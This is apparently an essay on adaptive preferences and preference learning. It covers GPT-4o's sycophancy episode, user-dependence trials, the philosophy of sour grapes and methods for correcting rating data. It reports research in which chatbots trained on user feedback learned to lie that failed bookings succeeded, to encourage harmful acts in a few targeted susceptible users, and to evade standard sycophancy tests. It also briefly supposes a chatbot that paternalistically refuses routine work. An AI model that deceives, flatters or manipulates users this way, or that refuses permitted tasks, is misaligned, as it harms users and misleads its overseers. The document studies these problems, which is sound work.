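The company hasn't published the weights, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins by 0.64 to 0.58 when the thumbs reward has a fifth of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.58 when it has two-fifths, even though the candid answer still scores higher on the main reward.

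OpenAI's automated tests generally showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

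In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help if people tire of flattery, but less if they come to depend on it, because optimizing for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing its users.

In this episode, users' approval did not track how much the model benefited them. They liked the model in a brief test, which left little time for their preferences to change. But user feedback after the release helped OpenAI notice the problem, so the fault lay partly in which feedback OpenAI had collected and how it had interpreted it.

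### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend. The GPT-4o they wanted back didn't include the sycophantic update, which had been gone since April. Within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers, but it removed it again in February 2026.

Users who complained when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o may simply have lost something good. Some had spent months learning how to get useful work out of it, and others liked its tone. OpenAI didn't give them time to try the replacement alongside it. Their complaints don't necessarily mean they were dependent on GPT-4o, just as a customer who complains when her bank removes its tellers isn't necessarily dependent on tellers.

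The protests may also have reflected a dependence that the product had encouraged. OpenAI was already using thumbs ratings to shape its models before the April update, so users' approval had probably helped make GPT-4o so warm. If people then grew attached to that warmth, their distress at losing it is poor evidence that it was good for them.

Both could be true, even of the same person. We can't tell from the protests how common either was, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post about it. It would help to know whether those who protested still wanted GPT-4o after a few months with another model, and whether they were better or worse off without it.

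### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on thumbs ratings might do (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Over several rounds of conversations, they trained small language models, mainly an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by a second language model.

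In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it agreed. It learned to encourage them, although almost all of its answers had been unproblematic at first.

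Few real users would reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so the researchers also tried a mixed population. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why a chatbot can learn to target so few users. Suppose that 98 users in 100 rate honest advice at 0.8 and harmful encouragement at 0.2, while the other two do the reverse. The ratings total 78.8 if everyone gets honest advice, 21.2 if everyone gets encouragement, and 80 if each user gets whichever she rates higher. Targeting the two users adds only 1.2 points, but the ratings include no penalty for it, and a company watching the average would hardly notice the change.

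Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, and missed it completely when only 2% of users were susceptible.

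In most of this experiment's settings, the users' standards stayed fixed and the chatbot learned to exploit them, so the experiment shows that users can approve of a chatbot that doesn't benefit them. In one setting, the chatbot came closer to influencing the users' standards. Users who followed bad advice, such as advice to start smoking, had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot learned to push them towards following it. But the researchers wrote that reaction into the simulation, and they call it unrealistic. No real person took part in the study, and today's models and training methods are very different from the ones it used.

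### Advice that people liked

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what a person had done, or planned to do, 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

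| Rating on a seven-point scale | Effect of the chatbot taking the person's side |
|---|---|
| Belief that she was in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

The other two experiments used imagined conflicts in which a large online group had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the results were similar. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

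The live experiment doesn't prove that the chatbot's agreement left people worse off, because those who were right about their conflict may have had nothing to repair. The experiments with imagined conflicts give stronger evidence of harm. None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore come from criticism increasing it rather than flattery reducing it.

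In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled versions of a chatbot: one that agreed with them, one that was impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version tended to say its advice was the most objective.

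These were single conversations, so they show what people already like. A developer who trained on such choices would get a more agreeable chatbot even if nobody's preferences changed.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for the same problem in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for any that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over her personal decisions. For example, Claude might agree that strangers were conspiring against her, or write every message she sent to a romantic partner.

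Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Milder cases were more frequent. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, often because they said in the same conversation that they regretted it.

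Thumbs ratings therefore seem able to reflect a harm the user notices before rating, but they can't reflect a false belief she still holds or a message she only comes to regret a week later.

The study mostly measured the risk of harm, because a conversation rarely shows what happened afterwards. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. The study is evidence that users' approval does not always match what benefits them.

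Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude and asking it to decide for them, which would be a kind of adaptation. But as Claude improved, people with simple complaints about its mistakes may also have stopped leaving ratings, making personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The study couldn't separate these explanations because it didn't follow individuals over time.

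### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

To find out whether exposure changes preferences, researchers have to assign people different chatbots at random and track their preferences over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial so far. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or cooler to varying degrees. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cool ones were formal and distant.

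In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cool ones. Developers usually collect comparisons in first meetings, and ratings from those meetings would exaggerate how much people go on enjoying warmth.

Other measures moved the opposite way. People became sadder about conversations ending as the month went on, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to that inclination a month later.

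Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it had risen over the month. The researchers treat this sadness as a measure of wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more fit a pattern of dependence. Warmth explains only some of these cases. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, one more person would show the pattern. Using a warm version for a month had no measurable benefit or harm to emotional or social health.

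This is evidence that preferences change through exposure. The strongest part is the comparison between warm and cool versions, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them. The comparison between one conversation and a month of them is weaker because it lacked random assignment. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and those who said they intended to seek companionship may not do so.

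The results also make it hard to say whether adaptation would push a developer toward or away from making a chatbot warm. A developer who trained on ratings given after a month of use would have less reason to make it warm than one who trained on first-day ratings, while one who rewarded the model when people came back might have more.

### Trials from 2026

In a second part of their work, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans spend three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Those with the agreeable chatbot came closer than the neutral group to treating it as an equal of friends and family when they wanted advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people.

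The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. That would be the reverse of lowered expectations, since people would rate their friends lower even though their friends hadn't changed. But the shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then held steady, so much of it may be a quick response to a pleasant chatbot rather than an effect that builds with use.

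*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reported two experiments that changed people's options directly. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect held whichever partner people had originally wanted.

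Most of that gap seems to have come from the conversations with strangers. The group sizes imply that about 68% of those who talked to the AI had initially chosen the AI, as had about 62% of those who talked to a stranger. So the AI's share rose by about two points in the first group and fell by about 17 in the second. People had expected strangers to be more judgemental than they turned out to be. Like the London commuters, they learned from trying an option they might have avoided.

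Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people. Daily conversations moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they became personal. This is better evidence of a lasting shift than a choice made right after a five-minute chat, but everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who didn't.

Other results are less clear:

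- **Seeking personal guidance.** *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people with a sycophantic chatbot increasingly turned to it with subjective personal questions over three weeks. The increase was not significant with a balanced or challenging one, but a direct test found no difference between the three trends (p = 0.990).
- **Habit.** A 21-day trial with 183 people, which *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes, compared daily chats with an AI companion and daily word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.
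- **A year of use.** *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people. Only 439 answered the second survey, and people whose social lives were already getting worse may have used the app more.
- **Giving it up.** *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), from November, recruited 2,895 people who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week and blocked access for a randomly chosen group. As its title states, going without made people less lonely. It concerns whether use tracks benefit, and doesn't show that the assistants had changed what people wanted.

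*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that controlled trials typically last weeks and that AI companies hold most of the data that could cover longer periods. People who used GPT-4o every day for a year may have adapted far more than anyone in these trials, or may have lost interest.

### What the companies say they want

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now say that a user's approval in the moment isn't the goal. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. In October 2025 it added a section on supporting people's real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could add to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic rules out flattery and any attempt to maximise engagement or reliance for its own sake.

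These aims fit the evidence well, but writing them down doesn't ensure that training follows them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, and the company concluded that such goals need to be "backed by strong evals".

At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not much change how common the problem was. That is better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but the reward model also did little to discourage the behaviour.

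## When should an adapted preference still count?

An adapted preference should usually count if the person keeps it when the option she used to prefer is available again on fair terms, and if it does her no clear harm. It should count for less if she holds it only because she has given up on something better. Since the early 1980s, philosophers have argued about how to tell these cases apart, and none of their tests gets every case right.

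Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit the preference or by changing the preference to fit the facts. A broadband company can answer the phone sooner, or it can get its customers to stop minding the wait. If only satisfaction matters, the two are equally good. Zinke argues that changing the preference sometimes seems right, so the difficulty is saying when.

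### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour grapes*, notes that a utilitarian who counts only what individuals want would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Elster reserves the term "adaptive preference" for unintended changes like the fox's, which happen because it is painful to want what one can't have. Someone who misses a promotion may tell herself that her bosses fear her ability, which is a mistake about the facts. She may decide that the top job was never worth having, which is sour grapes. Or she may deliberately rearrange her life to enjoy the free time that the lesser job leaves her. Elster calls this last response character planning and doesn't object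 to it, because she is shaping her own wants. He thinks planners tend to raise their opinion of what they have, whereas people with sour grapes lower their opinion of what they lack, often by more than they need to.

Elster also separates adaptation from learning. A farm labourer who prefers the countryside might move to the city and come to prefer living there. If he has learned what the city offers, moving back won't change his mind, but if he has only got used to it, his old preference will return. Elster warns that this test can mislead, because some addictions are irreversible too. The London commuters who kept their new route after the Tube strike seem to have learned by this standard. Elster would have society act on learned preferences, and he suggests letting people try alternatives without committing themselves. But he worries about taking this too far, because people who had to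 move between town and country every second year would be well informed but would have "less substance as persons".

Elster's underlying concern is autonomy, roughly whether a person's wants are her own. He admits that he can't define it, but he thinks it can matter more than contentment. A classic study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. One explanation Elster considers is that soldiers with a real chance of promotion allowed themselves to want it. If that explanation is right, better options can make people less satisfied, and a company that judged a change by user ratings alone might reverse an improvement.

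### Content with little

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) focuses more on whether contentment is good evidence of welfare than on how a preference arose. He imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made satisfied with his lot, and finds it hard to believe that this man is doing well. People defeated by life may "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people routinely want. Sen accepts that desires are evidence of what people value, but he objects to treating the strength of a desire, or the fact of a choice, as a measure of how well off someone is.

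He also describes a trap in comparing satisfaction over time. It fits the customer from the earlier example who came to expect less. Writing $U_1$ for her ratings before and $U_2$ for her ratings after,

$$U_2(\text{staff}) > U_2(\text{machine}) > U_1(\text{staff}) > U_1(\text{machine}).$$

She prefers the staff to the machine in both periods, yet she is more satisfied with the machine now than she was with the staff before. Sen argues that ranking goods by a person's preferences is different from comparing her levels of total satisfaction, and that the two can give opposite answers even if her ranking never changes.

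Health surveys provide some evidence about how far to trust people who say they are content. In a medical journal article, Sen compared how much illness people reported in the United States, in Kerala, and in Bihar, an Indian state with much poorer services than Kerala. People in Bihar reported the least illness and people in the United States the most, probably because people with more schooling and better access to doctors recognise more of their illnesses.

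In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues used Indian national surveys from 1995 to 2004 to test whether deprivation stops people noticing or reporting illness. If it did, people with no education should have reported less illness than the best educated, but they reported more. So deprived people's complaints are informative, although the surveys don't rule out that these people understate how much worse off they are. If someone has had bad service for years, it seems reasonable to trust their poor ratings more than their good ones.

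Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach into a political theory, goes further in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). She holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and accepts that many women have not wanted some of them for themselves.

### In defence of adapting

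Other philosophers think this suspicion goes too far. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many preferences that look like sour grapes are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them is what matters. Suppose a woman can't afford to live by the sea, takes up hill walking instead, and comes to love it. She can know that she started because of house prices and still be glad she did.

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, discusses disabled people who say that their lives go well. Someone who already believes that disability makes life worse will be tempted to attribute their satisfaction to adaptation, and then nothing these people say can count against the belief. In a passage that Marsh (2019) quotes in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, Barnes compares today's common sense about disability with the common sense of the 1950s, when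 most people thought it less good to be gay than straight. A philosopher then could have dismissed a happy gay man's account of his own life in the same way.

Serene Khader accepts that some adapted preferences are a problem, but she argued in 2011 that not every case fits Elster's account, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. She is concerned with preferences that get in the way of a person's flourishing, which she calls "inappropriately adaptive", even though the person may be thinking for herself competently. In her later essay *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader disputes the familiar story that girls in poor countries leave school because they can't make decisions about their lives. A girl whose family can't pay the fees may be deciding sensibly among bad options, and so may a customer who puts up with a phone menu.

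### Four tests

These arguments yield four tests of an adapted preference: how it arose, whether the person would endorse it if she knew how it arose, whether it persists when the lost option becomes available again, and whether it leaves her worse off by an independent standard.

The origin test comes from Elster. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that it can't simply rule out preferences that form unconsciously, because most of them do, including the wish to eat and sleep. Colburn proposes to object only to covert influence, which has to stay hidden from the person to work. The fox couldn't go on calling the grapes sour if he admitted that his reason was that they were out of reach, but a customer who likes the cash machine because it is quick can say so and go on liking it. This rule is better, but applying it requires knowing what goes on in someone's head.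 It also does little to show whether the preference is a good one to have now, since even a strike can lead people to a better route.

Bruckner's emphasis on the person's own appraisal suggests the endorsement test, but the standard a person uses to appraise her preferences may have adapted too. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman was raised to believe that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. The test would discount her reluctance because of a standard she learned growing up. It can also discount a harmless taste if a person is embarrassed to learn that it came from an advertisement.

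Elster suggests the restored-option test when he writes about freedom. If someone wants a thing and knows she is free to do without it, a lack of alternatives can't be what makes her want it. He concedes that other "disreputable psychic mechanisms" could still make her want it. Habit could be one, and the expense or effort of switching, or poor self-control, could also keep her where she is.

He tentatively adds a condition that doesn't require bringing anything back. Let $P_1$ mean "preferred when the options are $S_1$" and $P_2$ mean "preferred when they are $S_2$". Then for no two options $x$ and $y$ should it be true that

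$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x.$$

Losing one option shouldn't reverse someone's ranking of the others. A fox who gives up on grapes he can't reach shouldn't also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Likewise, a customer who preferred email to the chatbot should still prefer it after the company closes its phone line. But if the closure led her to try the chatbot properly for the first time, she may have changed her ranking because she learned something. The company would need to rule that out before treating the reversal as a reason to discount her new preference.

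The welfare test comes from Sen, Nussbaum and Khader. It can identify harm that the person has stopped noticing, which the other tests may miss. But someone has to set the standard of welfare, and Barnes's example shows how wrong that standard can be. The test can also lead us to blame a preference for harm that the options caused. A caller who has stopped hoping to reach a person may be worse off than she was five years ago, but staying angry about it would not make her better off.

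### Four people

Here are the tests applied to a typical person of each kind. The verdicts are judgements, and details of someone's life could change any of them.

| | Origin | Endorsement | Restored option | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual cash-machine user | Doubtful: she stopped comparing years ago | Passes: it saves her time | Passes, if a teller is still nearby and free | Passes |
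| New Jersey driver who likes attendants | Doubtful: he grew up with the ban | Passes: he may even be proud of it | Probably passes, judging by Oregon | Passes, at a cost of a few cents a gallon |
| Caller resigned to a phone menu | Fails: she gave up hope | Uncertain | Fails: she would take a person if one answered quickly | Fails if her problem goes unsolved |
| Heavy feed user | Mixed: some tastes she found, some the feed promoted | Often fails: she wants to use it less | Passes: she could leave today and doesn't | Varies widely |

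Only the origin test gives a reason to doubt the cash-machine user's preference. It should still count, because she has no reason to think about tellers every time she wants $40.

Circumstances shaped the New Jersey driver's taste even more, since the ban probably began before he was born. But drivers in Washington State like self-service for much the same reason, and so does almost everyone who likes the way things are done at home. If we disqualified every preference with a doubtful origin, hardly any would be left. Oregon's experience suggests that the taste can outlast a ban, but some drivers there just didn't know how to work the pump, so the table uses "probably".

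The caller comes closest to Elster's fox, though that depends on how she stopped caring. If she decided that waiting in phone queues wasn't worth her time and put the matter out of her mind, Elster would call this character planning and respect it. Sen would point out that her bill is still wrong. Both can be right, because she has sensibly accepted a bad service, and her calm is not evidence that the service is good.

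The restored-option test and the endorsement test can conflict, as the heavy feed user shows. She could switch to a chronological feed or delete the app, but every day she does neither. Yet most people in the time-limit experiment chose to restrict their own use. The endorsement test is the better guide in her case, because habit and poor self-control could explain why she stays. The restored-option test has another problem with the students who wished that nobody on campus had TikTok. The option they had lost was a campus without the app, and no student could restore it alone.

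When the tests disagree about an ordinary service, the most weight should probably go to what a person chooses once the missing option is restored, because she decides for herself and no one has to guess what she wants. Her considered view should matter more when habit or poor self-control could explain her choice. An independent standard should matter more when the stakes are high, as with medical advice or debt. If a preference has a doubtful origin, that is a reason to apply the other tests, but it is never enough on its own to discount the preference.

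### When the supplier sets the terms

Cost-driven preferences need separate treatment because the customer's taste may not have changed. Suppose a bank spends $2 more to serve a customer at the counter than at a machine, and charges exactly $2 extra for the counter. A customer who would pay only $1 extra to see a teller uses the machine. She has made an ordinary trade-off, and nobody has wronged her. If the bank charges $3 extra instead, a customer who would pay $2.50 also uses the machine, even though she was willing to cover the full extra cost of counter service.

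A supplier can also make a machine more attractive either by making the human alternative worse or by improving the machine's offer. The broadband customer described earlier valued a person's help one point more than the chatbot's, and the long queue reduced the value of the person's help by three points. The company could have got the same result by leaving the queue alone and offering chatbot users a discount worth three points.

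| | Person | Chatbot | Chatbot's lead | Her best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Longer queue for a person | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Discount for using the chatbot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The chatbot leads by two points in both cases, so she is equally likely to choose it. But the queue makes her a point worse off than before, and the discount makes her two points better off. A developer who saw only her choices couldn't tell whether she had faced the queue or the discount.

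When a customer prefers the machine because it costs less, how much that preference should count therefore depends on the terms she was offered. If the price gap reflects what each option costs to provide, and she can still buy the alternative, choosing the machine is like buying the cheaper loaf of bread. If the supplier widened the gap to steer her, her choice is weaker evidence of which service she would pick at a fair price. If the supplier withdrew the alternative altogether, her use of the machine is almost no evidence of what she prefers. Her choice is stronger evidence if she stays when she could easily move to a rival with a short queue.

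A customer may really prefer the machine on the terms she has and still have a separate complaint if she now does the work or the waiting while the company keeps the saving. Oregon's rural drivers did get something back, in cheaper petrol. Whether customers share in the saving is mainly a question of fairness, but it also affects the evidence of what they prefer, because those who got nothing in return may be using the machine only because the alternative got worse.

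Preferences can adapt to what a supplier offers without the supplier planning it. Elster argues that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that this benefit doesn't explain the contentment, because the subjects adapt to spare themselves the pain of wanting more. A company whose customers expect less each year may likewise be profiting from a change it never intended. So the fact that a supplier gained isn't evidence that it manipulated its customers. But even if it didn't manipulate them, their satisfaction is no better a measure of the service than if it had.

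### Customers who can't adapt as easily

Even a preference that passes every test is evidence only about the person who holds it. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that the standard of living depends on what people can do and be, and that the same goods can support very different lives. A touchscreen till is quick for a shopper with good eyesight and steady hands, but it may be the hardest part of the trip for someone with a tremor.

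Average satisfaction can rise even when some people end up much worse off. Suppose 100 customers each rate a service 6 when staff serve them after a wait. A machine then replaces the staff. Ninety customers learn to use it well and rate it 7, while the other ten can't and rate it 2. The average rises to 6.5, but the ratings of those ten customers fall by four points each.

The 90 customers who adapted to the machine have done nothing wrong, and their preference is sound. But as they stop using the counter, the case for keeping it open weakens, so the others can lose the only option that works for them. This is a good reason to look separately at the customers a machine serves worst, who will often include older and disabled people.

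These customers are easy to misread in either direction. One who still complains after three years may be judging the service by the standard everyone used to apply, which would make her complaint more informative than her neighbours' contentment. One who has stopped complaining may have given up. But a deaf customer who calls text chat the best service she has ever had probably means it, and treating her as resigned would be the mistake Barnes warns about. Age is a poor guide too, since many older people took to electronic banking. It is sensible to ask people what they can do with each option and to keep a member of staff available.

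### The charge of paternalism

Discounting what people say they want can be insulting, and it tends to happen to people whom others already ignore. If a developer decides that a user's approval doesn't count because her preferences have adapted, it puts its own view of what is good for her above hers. A chatbot built on that principle might refuse to write a user's routine email on the grounds that she ought to want to write it herself.

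The political philosopher Begon distinguishes a preference that is irrational, or a poor guide to its holder's interests, from one that is a poor guide to what its holder is entitled to. A customer who no longer minds a forty-minute wait may be entirely rational, but her patience doesn't settle how quickly the company ought to answer.

Nussbaum would target what people are able to do and let them choose whether to do it. For example, a company could reopen its phone line and still let customers who prefer the chatbot use it. She admits that this doesn't completely solve the problem, because the kind of choice she values involves more critical reflection than many people engage in. Khader would involve the people concerned in the decision. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an approach that lets public institutions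 intervene without denying people's agency and that appeals to their own deeply held desires for flourishing.

These replies justify adding options better than removing them. New Jersey protects drivers who like attendants by forbidding everyone else to pump their own gas, which is much harder to defend than requiring stations to keep an attendant. Leaving things alone isn't neutral either, since a company that trains on its customers' present preferences is relying on options it chose for them.

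Adding an option costs money, however. First Chicago's complaint about subsidised tellers would apply equally to a phone line that most customers never call. Some of those customers might gladly pay for it, but others might not, and they also have a claim to be asked.

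## How should preference learning treat preferences formed under changed options?

The smallest change developers can make to account for changed options is to record the length of the queue with each choice, and the largest is to stop using preferences as the target. The simpler methods correct for the burden an option places on people today. Correcting for what people have come to expect takes more work, and eventually someone has to decide how far a system may change its users.

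### Record what people could have chosen

Suppose a bank's customers can use a machine at once or wait 20 minutes for a member of staff, and 90% use the machine. A logit choice model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to everyday choices, turns that share into a gap in value. If the model leaves out the queue, the machine seems better by

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.2.$$

Now suppose each minute of waiting lowers a customer's score for an option by 0.15 points. The queue then lowers the staff's score by 3 points, so without it the staff would score 3 − 2.2 = 0.8 points higher than the machine. With equal waits, only $1/(1+e^{0.8})$, or 31%, of customers would choose the machine.

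We can't tell from a single queue length how much customers mind each minute of waiting. Customers who love the staff but hate waiting could produce the same 90% as customers who dislike the staff and don't mind waiting. But suppose the queue is sometimes only ten minutes, and two-thirds of customers use the machine then. The machine's lead is now ln 2, or 0.7. The ten-minute difference in the queue has changed the lead by 1.5 points, or 0.15 a minute.

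This works only if similar customers come at both times. If the long queues form at lunchtime, when people are in a hurry, the comparison will exaggerate how much customers mind each minute of waiting. The bank could avoid this by moving randomly chosen customers up the queue.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this approach to many other kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c^*$ from an option set $C$, with probability

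$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward function the system is trying to learn, $\psi$ translates each option into what the system would do, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the better option. For example, if someone switches a robot off when they could have let it carry on, the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

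The same approach helps interpret a thumbs up. People tend to reward or punish a system for how well it did relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a thumbs down as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. Suppose a service has a quality of 5, and $\beta$ is 1. Customers who expect 7 give it a thumbs up 12% of the time, and customers who expect 5 do so 50% of the time. If the developer also asked customers what they had expected, it could recover the same quality from both groups.

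Recording the option set is easy when the company controls it, since most companies already log their queues and prices. It is much harder for a general chatbot, because the log doesn't show the user's alternatives. Someone who asks for advice about a break-up at three in the morning may be choosing between the chatbot, a friend who is asleep and a therapist with a six-week waiting list. Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer who guesses the option set may guess wrong and learn the wrong reward.

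The formula can also make the effect of similar options look like a change in taste. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the formula assumes removing one option leaves the ratio between the others' shares unchanged. Suppose 50 customers phone, 25 email and 25 use the chatbot, then the company closes the phone line. The formula predicts an even split between email and the chatbot. If the people who phoned wanted to deal with a human being, they will all email, and the split will be 75 to 25. The developer might conclude that customers had grown fonder of email, although nobody's preferences had changed.

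A more basic limit is that the queue is only part of the reason customers choose the machine. A customer who has come to expect little from the staff, or no longer thinks of them, may choose the machine even when there is no queue.

### Ask people who can compare

The most direct way to find out what such customers want is to give some of them the old option back. The broadband company could choose 800 customers at random and give them a quick line that reaches a person within four minutes for the next three months. Half could use the line whenever they liked, while the other half would have to use it for their first two problems and could then choose.

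If the first group goes straight back to the phone, those customers probably wanted a person all along. If only the second group does, customers had forgotten what the phone line was like or underestimated it. If neither group does, most customers probably prefer the chatbot, either because it is good or because they have learned to use it well. With 400 people in each group, the company could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

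The trial need not cost much. At the $3.40 per staffed conversation that Tannenbaum reported, serving 800 customers with five problems each would cost $13,600. Making the restored service realistic is harder. Staff who serve 800 people instead of the whole customer base may be unusually patient, and customers who know that the line will close in three months have little reason to get used to it. Some options also can't be restored for one person at a time. Researchers would have to randomise whole campuses to restore a campus without TikTok, for example.

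Asking people who have already used both services is cheaper, but they may not be typical. Someone who sought out a human agent last month probably wanted one more than most customers do, and someone who last spoke to one in 2015 is remembering a different service. Assigning the experience at random is better and need not take long. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with a stranger reduced the share of people who would choose an AI next time by about 17 percentage points.

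Developers can also compare new and long-term users on the same version of a system. If newcomers rate it 5 and long-term users rate it 7, the gap could come from skill, lower expectations or the departure of unhappy users. The long-term users' first ratings help separate these explanations. If they gave it 7 from the start, they haven't adapted, and the gap comes from unhappy users leaving.

A company can correct its average rating for departures by contacting a sample of the people who leave. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 customers stayed and rated the machine 7, while the other 40 rated it 2 and left. Ten interviews with customers who left might be enough to show how different their ratings are. Weighting the two groups by size then gives an average of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5. Angry customers may be the most willing to talk, which could skew the sample, so it helps to ask everyone for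 a rating as they cancel.

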